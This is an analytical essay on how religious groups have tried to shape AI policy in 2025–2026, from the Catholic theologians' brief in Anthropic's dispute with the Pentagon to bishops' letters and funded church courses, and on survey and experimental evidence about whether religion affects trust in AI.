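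The theologians oppose mass surveillance partly because of privacy and partly because of subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision. They argue that mass surveillance lets a remote authority monitor and judge people whose daily lives it knows nothing about, and that this weakens families, local police and state governments, which have to live with the results.

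On weapons, the theologians reason from just war theory, which permits an attack only if the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and spares people who are not fighting. They hold that judging whether a particular attack meets these conditions takes practical wisdom, "not mere pattern matching", and that a human being has to do it. They conclude that an autonomous weapon would fail the conditions "by definition", even if it were perfectly reliable.

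This argument from standing depends on the claim that only people can exercise practical wisdom, which the theologians assert more than they defend. It also relies on a theory that Pope Leo called outdated two months later. The theologians add an argument from accountability. In Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026), the philosopher Joseph Vukov, one of the main authors, asked "whom do you blame?" if no human takes part in a weapon's bad decision.

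Anthropic itself objected because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably. The theologians acknowledge that their position is stricter, but they sympathise with the company's. They cite the robotaxi company Waymo, which wants its cars to be at least ten times as safe as a human driver, and they think AI targeting is nowhere near that standard.

The theologians' brief asked the Washington court only to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that three judges refused on 8 April, although they agreed that a final decision should come quickly.

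Anthropic did better in a parallel case in California. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She did not rule on whether autonomous weapons are moral. She relied on earlier cases to find that Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public concern, though the theologians' point that it was defending an old moral principle might have supported the same finding. As evidence that the measures discouraged others from speaking, she cited briefs from trade associations and from 38 people who work on AI, but not the theologians' brief.

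Anthropic's refusal can't be credited to the theologians either. According to Lin's order, the company's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited both uses.

Her ruling also does little to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, because even if Anthropic wins every case, the Pentagon could still buy a more compliant company's model to select targets. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, insisted that it was still a designated risk. In late August, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic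 blacklist*, 2026), and a separate designation under another law was still before the Washington court.

### Letters against federal preemption

In May 2025, a group of evangelicals led by Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump about which kinds of AI to build. Richardson reports that they asked for "wise leadership", supported the rapid development of AI tools that solve practical problems, and opposed autonomous machines that nobody can control.

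The letter's writers had unusual access, since Rodriguez had read from the Bible at Trump's first inauguration. But the administration already wanted rapid development, so its support for AI tools is no evidence that the letter worked. The request to avoid uncontrollable machines would have required a change of policy, and none followed. The journalist Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted to rename AI "superintelligence" and planned "to encourage it, not rein it in".

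The other demand was about federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning a federal law or order that overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead pressured states through federal funding. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

Several Christian groups opposed preemption, which was voted down. According to Richardson, conservative leaders who had endorsed "A Future for the Family", a statement on technology in the magazine *First Things*, later criticised preemption. The National Association of Evangelicals and others, under the name "Logos and Sofia", urged Senate leaders to resist federal overreach. Richardson gives only the year of that appeal, 2025, so it may have come after the vote, when Congress took up the question again.

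Even if the groups did write in time, many others also opposed the measure, including forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, child-safety campaigners, and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. The decisive moment seems to have come when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had just negotiated, saying the measure could let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Conservative Christians share her concerns about children and conservatives, so they may have influenced her, but many other people share those concerns too. The margin is weak evidence of what persuaded senators, because even Ted Cruz, the measure's main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost.

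The victory was also incomplete. Supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill in late 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't strike down a state law by itself, and the national law that officials were to propose under this one was not to override state child-safety laws. Religious groups had wanted such an exemption, but so had many parents and Republican governors. In September 2026 Christian still described the federal government as favouring minimal controls while individual states pursued their own.

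### Catholic bishops in Washington and Brussels

Six committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) wrote to Congress about artificial intelligence in June 2025. Their letter covers family life, work, healthcare, education, politics, war and the environment, according to the USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*. The conference's communications committee also supports legislation that would promote "the moral agency of humans in decision-making" and address bias, data protection, accountability and jobs.

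These requests are harder to assess than the evangelicals' defence of state laws, which a senator could support or oppose with one vote. Sponsors of almost any AI bill could claim that it promotes moral agency. In their letter, the bishops are firmest about war, insisting that human beings keep control of "any weapon system". Congress could write that into a defence budget. The Pentagon has been moving in another direction. In January 2026 Hegseth told it to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and he dismissed "utopian idealism" in the heading above that instruction.

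Pope Leo's call for law and independent oversight in his encyclical gave the American bishops more to ask for. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, predicted a new conflict with the Trump administration, which had worked aggressively to deregulate AI. In his September speech to the UN, Trump clearly rejected what Leo had asked for, though he was discussing AI policy in general and not replying to Leo.

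The bishops have since organised themselves better. The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026) reports that their doctrine committee would coordinate the conference's work on AI. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that in September they set up a task force and met technology leaders. The task force is too new to have changed any law.

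That month, several AI executives also called for a slowdown, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes the Catholic question-answering tool Magisterium AI, told Christian that the warnings were "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Green, the Santa Clara ethicist, thought people should respect the warnings because they came from those closest to the technology.

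Leo had asked for a slower pace four months earlier, and Anthropic's leaders certainly knew this, since their colleague Christopher Olah had spoken at the encyclical's launch. He may therefore have had some influence on them. But Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January, before the encyclical, and engineers can become alarmed simply by watching their own systems improve. Green took the warnings seriously because of the engineers' expertise, not their agreement with Leo.

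The EU's treaties oblige its institutions to hold a regular dialogue with churches. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, took part in the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI and asked for rules centred on the human person. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and override them.

The bishops got much of what they wanted, but probably not because they asked for it. An expert group appointed by the Commission had already listed human oversight among its requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and consumer groups, trade unions and many members of the European Parliament wanted it too. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, the area where Catholic teaching is strictest. That exemption would be surprising if the bishops had been the main influence on the law.

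### Who pays for faith engagement

Religious groups often need outside money to work on AI, and some of it comes from organisations that promote their own policies. The most prominent is the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns against autonomous weapons and uncontrolled superintelligence. It has a programme for religious communities and employs a liaison to them in the United States.

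The institute funds Religious Voices and Responsible AI, a project that prepares churches and mosques to discuss AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, runs the project with AI and Faith and announced it in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The pilot year focused on evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The organisers want to give clergy teaching material and then "channel those voices into policy conversations", partly through an online hub that lists opportunities to comment on proposed rules.

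AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes two five-unit courses, one Christian and one Muslim, with free materials that include guides for discussion leaders. A group learns how AI works, studies the ethical questions through its own tradition and decides in the last unit what to do about them. The organisers expect members of the same group to reach different conclusions. They say that eight local partners tested the courses and name seven, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena, Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley.

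The website names its funder, and scholars of each tradition helped create the courses. Nothing suggests that the institute dictated the content, but a funder can also influence a debate by choosing which discussions to pay for. A congregation that spends five weeks on the risks of powerful AI will probably have more to say about them than about, for example, whether its members can afford the technology. If twenty members then write to their senator, she will see that they are worried but may not know that one organisation paid for the course they all took. She should know this when she weighs their letters.

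The institute's own positions also resemble some religious demands. On 22 October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The next day, the Christian and Jewish leaders who met in Rome signed a statement with nearly the same condition. A legislator therefore shouldn't count the two statements as independent judgements. The similarity doesn't show that the institute wrote the leaders' text, since people who share a worry often adopt wording already in circulation.

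Some religious positions predate this money. The Holy See opposed autonomous weapons in 2013, the year before the institute existed. The Catholic theologians stated that nobody except themselves and their lawyers had contributed money to their brief, and that many of them disagree with Anthropic about what good AI can do. But non-financial ties can also affect independence, and Green, who helped write the brief, also took part in Anthropic's consultations with religious thinkers.

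Companies also fund religious work on AI, and they have a more direct interest in what governments do. Anyone who dismisses the Religious Voices courses because of their funding has at least as much reason to be suspicious of a church programme paid for by a company that sells AI.

### The argument from Manila

Michael DeLashmutt, an Episcopal priest and theologian in New York, worries in Religion News Service's *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* that religious critics of AI speak mainly for rich institutions. He wrote the article at a conference of Anglican colleges and universities. Before the conference, he and his colleagues surveyed 30 leaders from 12 countries. Twenty-four of their institutions already used AI in teaching, and 20 encouraged students to use it with guidance. North Americans worried most about the environment and about what AI would do to education. Leaders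 from poorer countries more often mentioned cost, infrastructure and fair access.

A college in Chennai uses AI to help produce teaching materials for language communities that would otherwise struggle to get them. A wealthy university that refuses AI can still offer its students a large library, small classes and specialist staff, but a poor college may have nothing to offer in its place. DeLashmutt paraphrases a Kenyan colleague as saying that what looks like a shortcut to one person may be the only path open to another, and he concludes that principled resistance to AI can become "a luxury good".

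The survey is small, and nearly half of the respondents came from India, as DeLashmutt acknowledges. The respondents were also leaders, and students might be less enthusiastic. But the argument doesn't depend much on the numbers. It is a serious objection to treating refusal as the obviously moral choice, and it gives religious bodies a different request to make of governments, such as funding for internet access and for tools in neglected languages.

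The argument is less effective against regulation or a slowdown, because DeLashmutt wants wider adoption of AI, while executives and theologians who call for a slowdown want companies to develop the most powerful systems more carefully. A college in Chennai could keep its translation software even if the next generation of models arrived two years late. It would lose more from a rule that made existing tools expensive, and DeLashmutt warns that costly subscriptions could deepen the inequalities he wants AI to reduce.

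Church leaders in poorer countries differ in their priorities. *Asian bishops urge safeguards on artificial intelligence use* (Damicog, 2026) reports that the Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences has urged Asian church leaders to set up ethical safeguards for AI and teach digital literacy. The federation was concerned about online exploitation and misinformation, which can harm people who have a cheap phone and no university place.

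## Whether religion changes how far people trust AI

Religious bodies might influence what believers think about AI even where they have little effect on the law. Whether religious people trust AI more or less than other people do is a separate question from whether a religious statement changes anyone's mind. A Catholic nurse may distrust diagnostic software because of her upbringing, without having heard of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Her colleague may read it, agree with all of it, and keep accepting whatever the software proposes.

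### Reminders of God

The best-known research suggests that religion makes people more open to AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) report eight experiments with 2,462 participants. They preregistered all eight, recording their plans before collecting the data. In each experiment, they prompted some participants, but not others, to think about God, then measured how willing people were to consider an AI's recommendation. The recommendations covered entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures, among other things.

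Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes some of the reminders of God that researchers studied. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, people in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. A third compared the choices of people at different distances from a place of worship. When people had God in mind, they relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider AI. Keisha Cutright, a marketing professor at Duke University, said people still didn't prefer AI to humans, but the choice was "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations".

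To explain this, Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and so reduces a human adviser's advantage over AI. Two of the experiments supported this account. Another tested the rival idea that people associate AI with God because both are mysterious, and found no support for it.

On this account, people favor AI only because they think less of human advisers, without having learned anything good about it. The reasoning also leaves out the fact that fallible people built the AI. A Southern Baptist who believes that the Fall has damaged AI as well as people would have no reason to prefer it.

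Karataş and Cutright also looked at data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use robo-advisors, programs that give automated investment advice. The pattern matched their experiments. But these data are observational, and religious and secular investors may also differ in age, income or access to an affordable human adviser. The large sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove those differences.

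### The failed replication

A year later, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. They found no effect distinguishable from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. If half the participants got the reminder and people overall split evenly between a human's recommendation and an AI's, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that 51.5 per cent of the reminded group chose the AI, compared with 48.5 per cent of the others.

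Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the effect might depend on whether participants really did the task meant to remind them of God, and on how they already felt about AI. The first suggestion is reasonable, since someone who types three careless words about God has probably not thought much about him. But if only half the participants took the task seriously, the effect among those who did would be about twice the average of 0.03, and 0.06 is still tiny. The second suggestion is harder to dismiss, because public feeling about AI has changed quickly. If it is right, though, the original finding may reflect how people felt about AI at the time more than it reflects the influence of religion.

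The failure is good evidence that a short online reminder of God does not reliably make people more willing to take advice from AI. Other researchers have also failed to reproduce a finding that such reminders make people take more risks. The original article reported nine studies, all with statistically significant results, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 participants in all, and neither found the effect.

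Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the other three experiments, which presumably include the clinic and the place of worship, and that they can't explain why the published effects failed to appear. People making a real decision about their teeth in a waiting room might respond differently from people filling in an online form. The replication also doesn't address the data on robo-advisors.

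It also doesn't show that religion has no influence on trust in AI. A single reminder of religion is a weak influence, and a woman who has prayed every morning for thirty years may already have formed habits of trust and suspicion that no writing task could add to.

### Comparing more and less religious people

Cutright also said that religious participants in her studies preferred AI recommendations more than non-religious participants did. This claim is about lasting differences between people, so a reminder's failure to have an effect doesn't refute it. Some other research is consistent with the claim. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study of students in Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that people who practised their religion more often were more willing to express trust in AI.

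The American surveys by Zheng and colleagues found that people who pray and attend services more often also ask chatbots for moral advice more often. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice. In the first survey, each extra point on the scale of religious practice went with about 0.2 points more agreement, even after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics. In the second, the same adjustment reduced the figure to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second survey also changed the wording slightly, from "accurate moral advice" to "moral advice". Religious people in these samples clearly asked chatbots for moral advice more often, but it is much less certain that they trusted them more.

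*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports a representative survey of 1,021 people in Chile and another survey of 411 religious Americans. More religious people were more anxious about AI in the Chilean survey and saw it as more of a threat in the American one. The researchers also asked the Americans whether they believed that God created humanity in his image and whether they disliked the idea of "playing God". They suggest that moral objections to interfering with nature, along with social identity, may partly explain the results. If so, some believers' unease is closer to an objection to AI's standing than to a worry about its errors.

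These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A person can worry about how AI will affect future generations and still ask a chatbot for personal advice, much like the practising Christians in Barna's survey who both trusted AI and worried about it. Attitudes also depend on the task. In Lifeway's survey of American Protestant churchgoers, according to Christianity Daily, 42 per cent of weekly attenders were open to AI in sermon preparation, compared with 48 per cent of those who attended less often. Devout people may be more wary of using AI for sermons than for choosing investments.

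Exposure to AI could also weaken religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. If that result holds up, following AI closely could make people less religious, and surveys would then show less faith among AI enthusiasts even if faith had no effect on trust in AI.

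### What national polls can show

Large national polls avoid some of the problems of small online samples, but their headline figures combine religious and non-religious adults. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of about 5,000 Americans surveyed by Pew said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed another 5,119 Americans in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 16 per cent expected AI to be positive for society and 40 per cent negative.

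Totals like these can't show whether believers differ from non-believers, but they can put a lower limit on the share of believers who hold a view. Roughly three in ten American adults have no religion. Even if all of them told Pew that AI should play no role in advising people about faith, about six in ten adults with a religion must have said so too.

The same reasoning is more informative when applied to a poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), which asked 1,604 American citizens whether they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only 7 per cent said yes, while 75 per cent said no. Even if everyone who said yes were religious, they would be only about a tenth of religious Americans. Whatever its effect on trust in AI, religion has not produced a large group of believers who would let AI make ethical decisions. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' results, because people can rely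 on a chatbot for moral advice without delegating the decision to it.

In the same poll, 17 per cent of respondents thought that AI can already think and reason better than humans, and 21 per cent thought it about as good. Since 75 per cent didn't trust it with ethical decisions, at least 13 per cent must rate its reasoning at least as highly as a human's and still not trust it with those decisions. They may think that ethics takes more than reasoning, or that such decisions belong to people however well a machine reasons, but the poll results don't show which.

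For policy, support for regulation matters more than trust. Someone who thinks highly of AI may still want strict rules because she expects everyone to use it. A national poll that asked about both trust and regulation and reported the answers by religion, attendance at services and political party would be better evidence than anything above.

### Polls after the encyclical

The Economist/YouGov poll ran from 29 May to 1 June 2026, starting four days after the Vatican announced *Magnifica Humanitas*. It included two statements that closely follow the encyclical's wording. Eighty-three per cent of respondents agreed that AI has no feelings such as joy or pain, and no inner understanding of things like love and friendship. Sixty-one per cent agreed that people can embrace AI for relieving suffering and opening new possibilities, so long as they do not abandon the human capacity for relationship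 and love.

The statements shown to respondents didn't mention Pope Leo, although Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, an article for OSV News, presents these figures as the shares of Americans who agreed with him. The poll shows that many Americans share these views, but not that they got them from the pope or knew he held them. Someone who dislikes Leo could also have agreed with both statements but rejected them if they had included his name.

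Some of this agreement probably already existed, at least among Catholics. ACS Technologies (2026), a company that sells church management software, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March, about a fifth of them Catholic, and concluded that many Catholics already shared Leo's view that AI should serve people, not replace them. Americans were also becoming warier of AI for other reasons. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* finds that more of them than in past years think AI does more harm than good, and that fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly. If a poll next spring showed lower trust in AI than a year earlier, Leo's influence might explain part of the drop, but so might employers replacing staff with software.

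The encyclical's reach is hard to judge. WTTW News' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* describes an Instagram video with more than three million views, in which a Catholic woman and her friend drink margaritas while studying printed pages of the text. The view count doesn't show how many people read the encyclical. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), a survey of 1,848 Catholics taken in the week after the announcement, found that 9 per cent had never heard of Leo.

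The same Pew survey is one reason to expect the message to divide people. Seventy-eight per cent of American Catholics had a favourable view of Leo, but the share of Republican and Republican-leaning Catholics with an unfavourable view had risen from 6 to 22 per cent in under a year. Leo had been quarrelling with President Trump about the war with Iran. In April, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whose side they took on that war.

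| | Agree more with Leo | Agree more with Trump and Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 42% | 31% |
| Protestants | 39% | 44% |
| Democrats | 85% | 4% |
| Independents | 50% | 15% |
| Republicans | 10% | 66% |

Catholics were only three points more likely than Protestants to side with the pope, while Democrats were 75 points more likely than Republicans. Respondents had to choose between Leo and two politicians, which must have widened the gap between the parties. The disagreement over AI has been less personal so far. But Leo wants regulation and Trump has told the UN that he won't rein in AI, so Americans could come to see the encyclical as one side of a party dispute.

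No experiment seems to have tested whether hearing Leo's view, or any other religious leader's, makes people more likely to support human oversight of AI.

### The comparison with *Laudato Si'*

The nearest precedent is *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. McClenahan reports that CARA, a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University, later polled 1,342 American Catholics and found that only 33 per cent knew of the encyclical, while 72 per cent thought environmental justice a legitimate issue that needs urgent attention. At least 39 per cent therefore held that view without having heard of the encyclical, so people who agree with a pope were not necessarily persuaded by him.

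Low awareness also limits how far an encyclical can directly change public opinion. If *Laudato Si'* had changed the minds of a tenth of the Catholics who had heard of it, opinion among all American Catholics would have shifted by about three percentage points, which a poll of ordinary size could easily miss. However, an encyclical may reach people indirectly when a priest preaches its ideas without naming it.

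Research on whether *Laudato Si'* changed opinion is mixed. *The Francis Effect* (2015), by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 17 per cent of Americans, and 35 per cent of Catholics, said the pope's position had influenced their views on global warming. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and Francis had just toured the United States, which may also have affected their answers. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), by Li, Hilgard and colleagues, surveyed Americans around the time of the encyclical's release and found that awareness of it was not directly linked to greater concern about climate change. Liberals and conservatives who knew of it were further apart than those who didn't, and conservative Catholics tended to consider Francis less credible on the subject. The encyclical may not have caused that gap, because people who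 follow the news closely are more likely to have heard of it and are often more partisan to begin with.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. American opinion on climate change was already deeply divided by party in 2015, so conservative Catholics had a settled position to defend. Opinion on AI is less settled, so a pope might have more influence on it, although he has few people left to persuade of a statement that 83 per cent already agree with. *Laudato Si'* also warned of a slow and distant danger, while most people can test what Leo writes about chatbots on their own phones. And it is easier for one person to check a chatbot's answers than to do much about the climate. For AI, a change in behaviour might therefore matter more than a change in poll responses.

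### An experiment on the pope's message

Researchers could test the effect of Leo's message fairly cheaply by randomly dividing participants into four groups. The first would read nothing about AI. The second would read a short, unattributed argument that a person should review any decision to refuse someone a job, a loan or a benefit. The third would read the same words attributed to Pope Leo, and the fourth would read them attributed to a computer scientist. Everyone would then say whether they supported a law requiring such a review.

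The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the argument. The difference between the second and third would measure the effect of adding the pope's name, and the fourth group would show whether a secular expert's name has as large an effect. Researchers would need to record each person's religion and party beforehand, because the pope's name might win over Catholic Democrats and put off Catholic Republicans, making the average effect zero.

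Such an experiment would need a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups when a share *p* of people support the law, each group needs about

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

people. If about half support the law and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points, each group needs 1,600, or 6,400 in all. To learn about Catholics separately, they would need that many Catholics. The 1,848 in Pew's survey, split four ways, would reveal only differences of about nine points or more.

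Support for a law is only an opinion, so the researchers should also measure what people do. They should give everyone invented benefit claims to decide, with suggestions from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and count how often people accept the right and wrong suggestions. If readers of Leo's message rejected more of the wrong suggestions and still accepted the right ones, the message would have reduced deference in the way he hopes. If they rejected more of both, it would only have made them suspicious of AI. Repeating the task a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

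However, reading one paragraph on a screen isn't much like belonging to a church. A diocese could help researchers by randomly assigning parishes to study the encyclical in either spring or autumn. Researchers would survey parishioners in both groups over the summer, including those who skipped the classes, because those who attend probably agree with the pope already.
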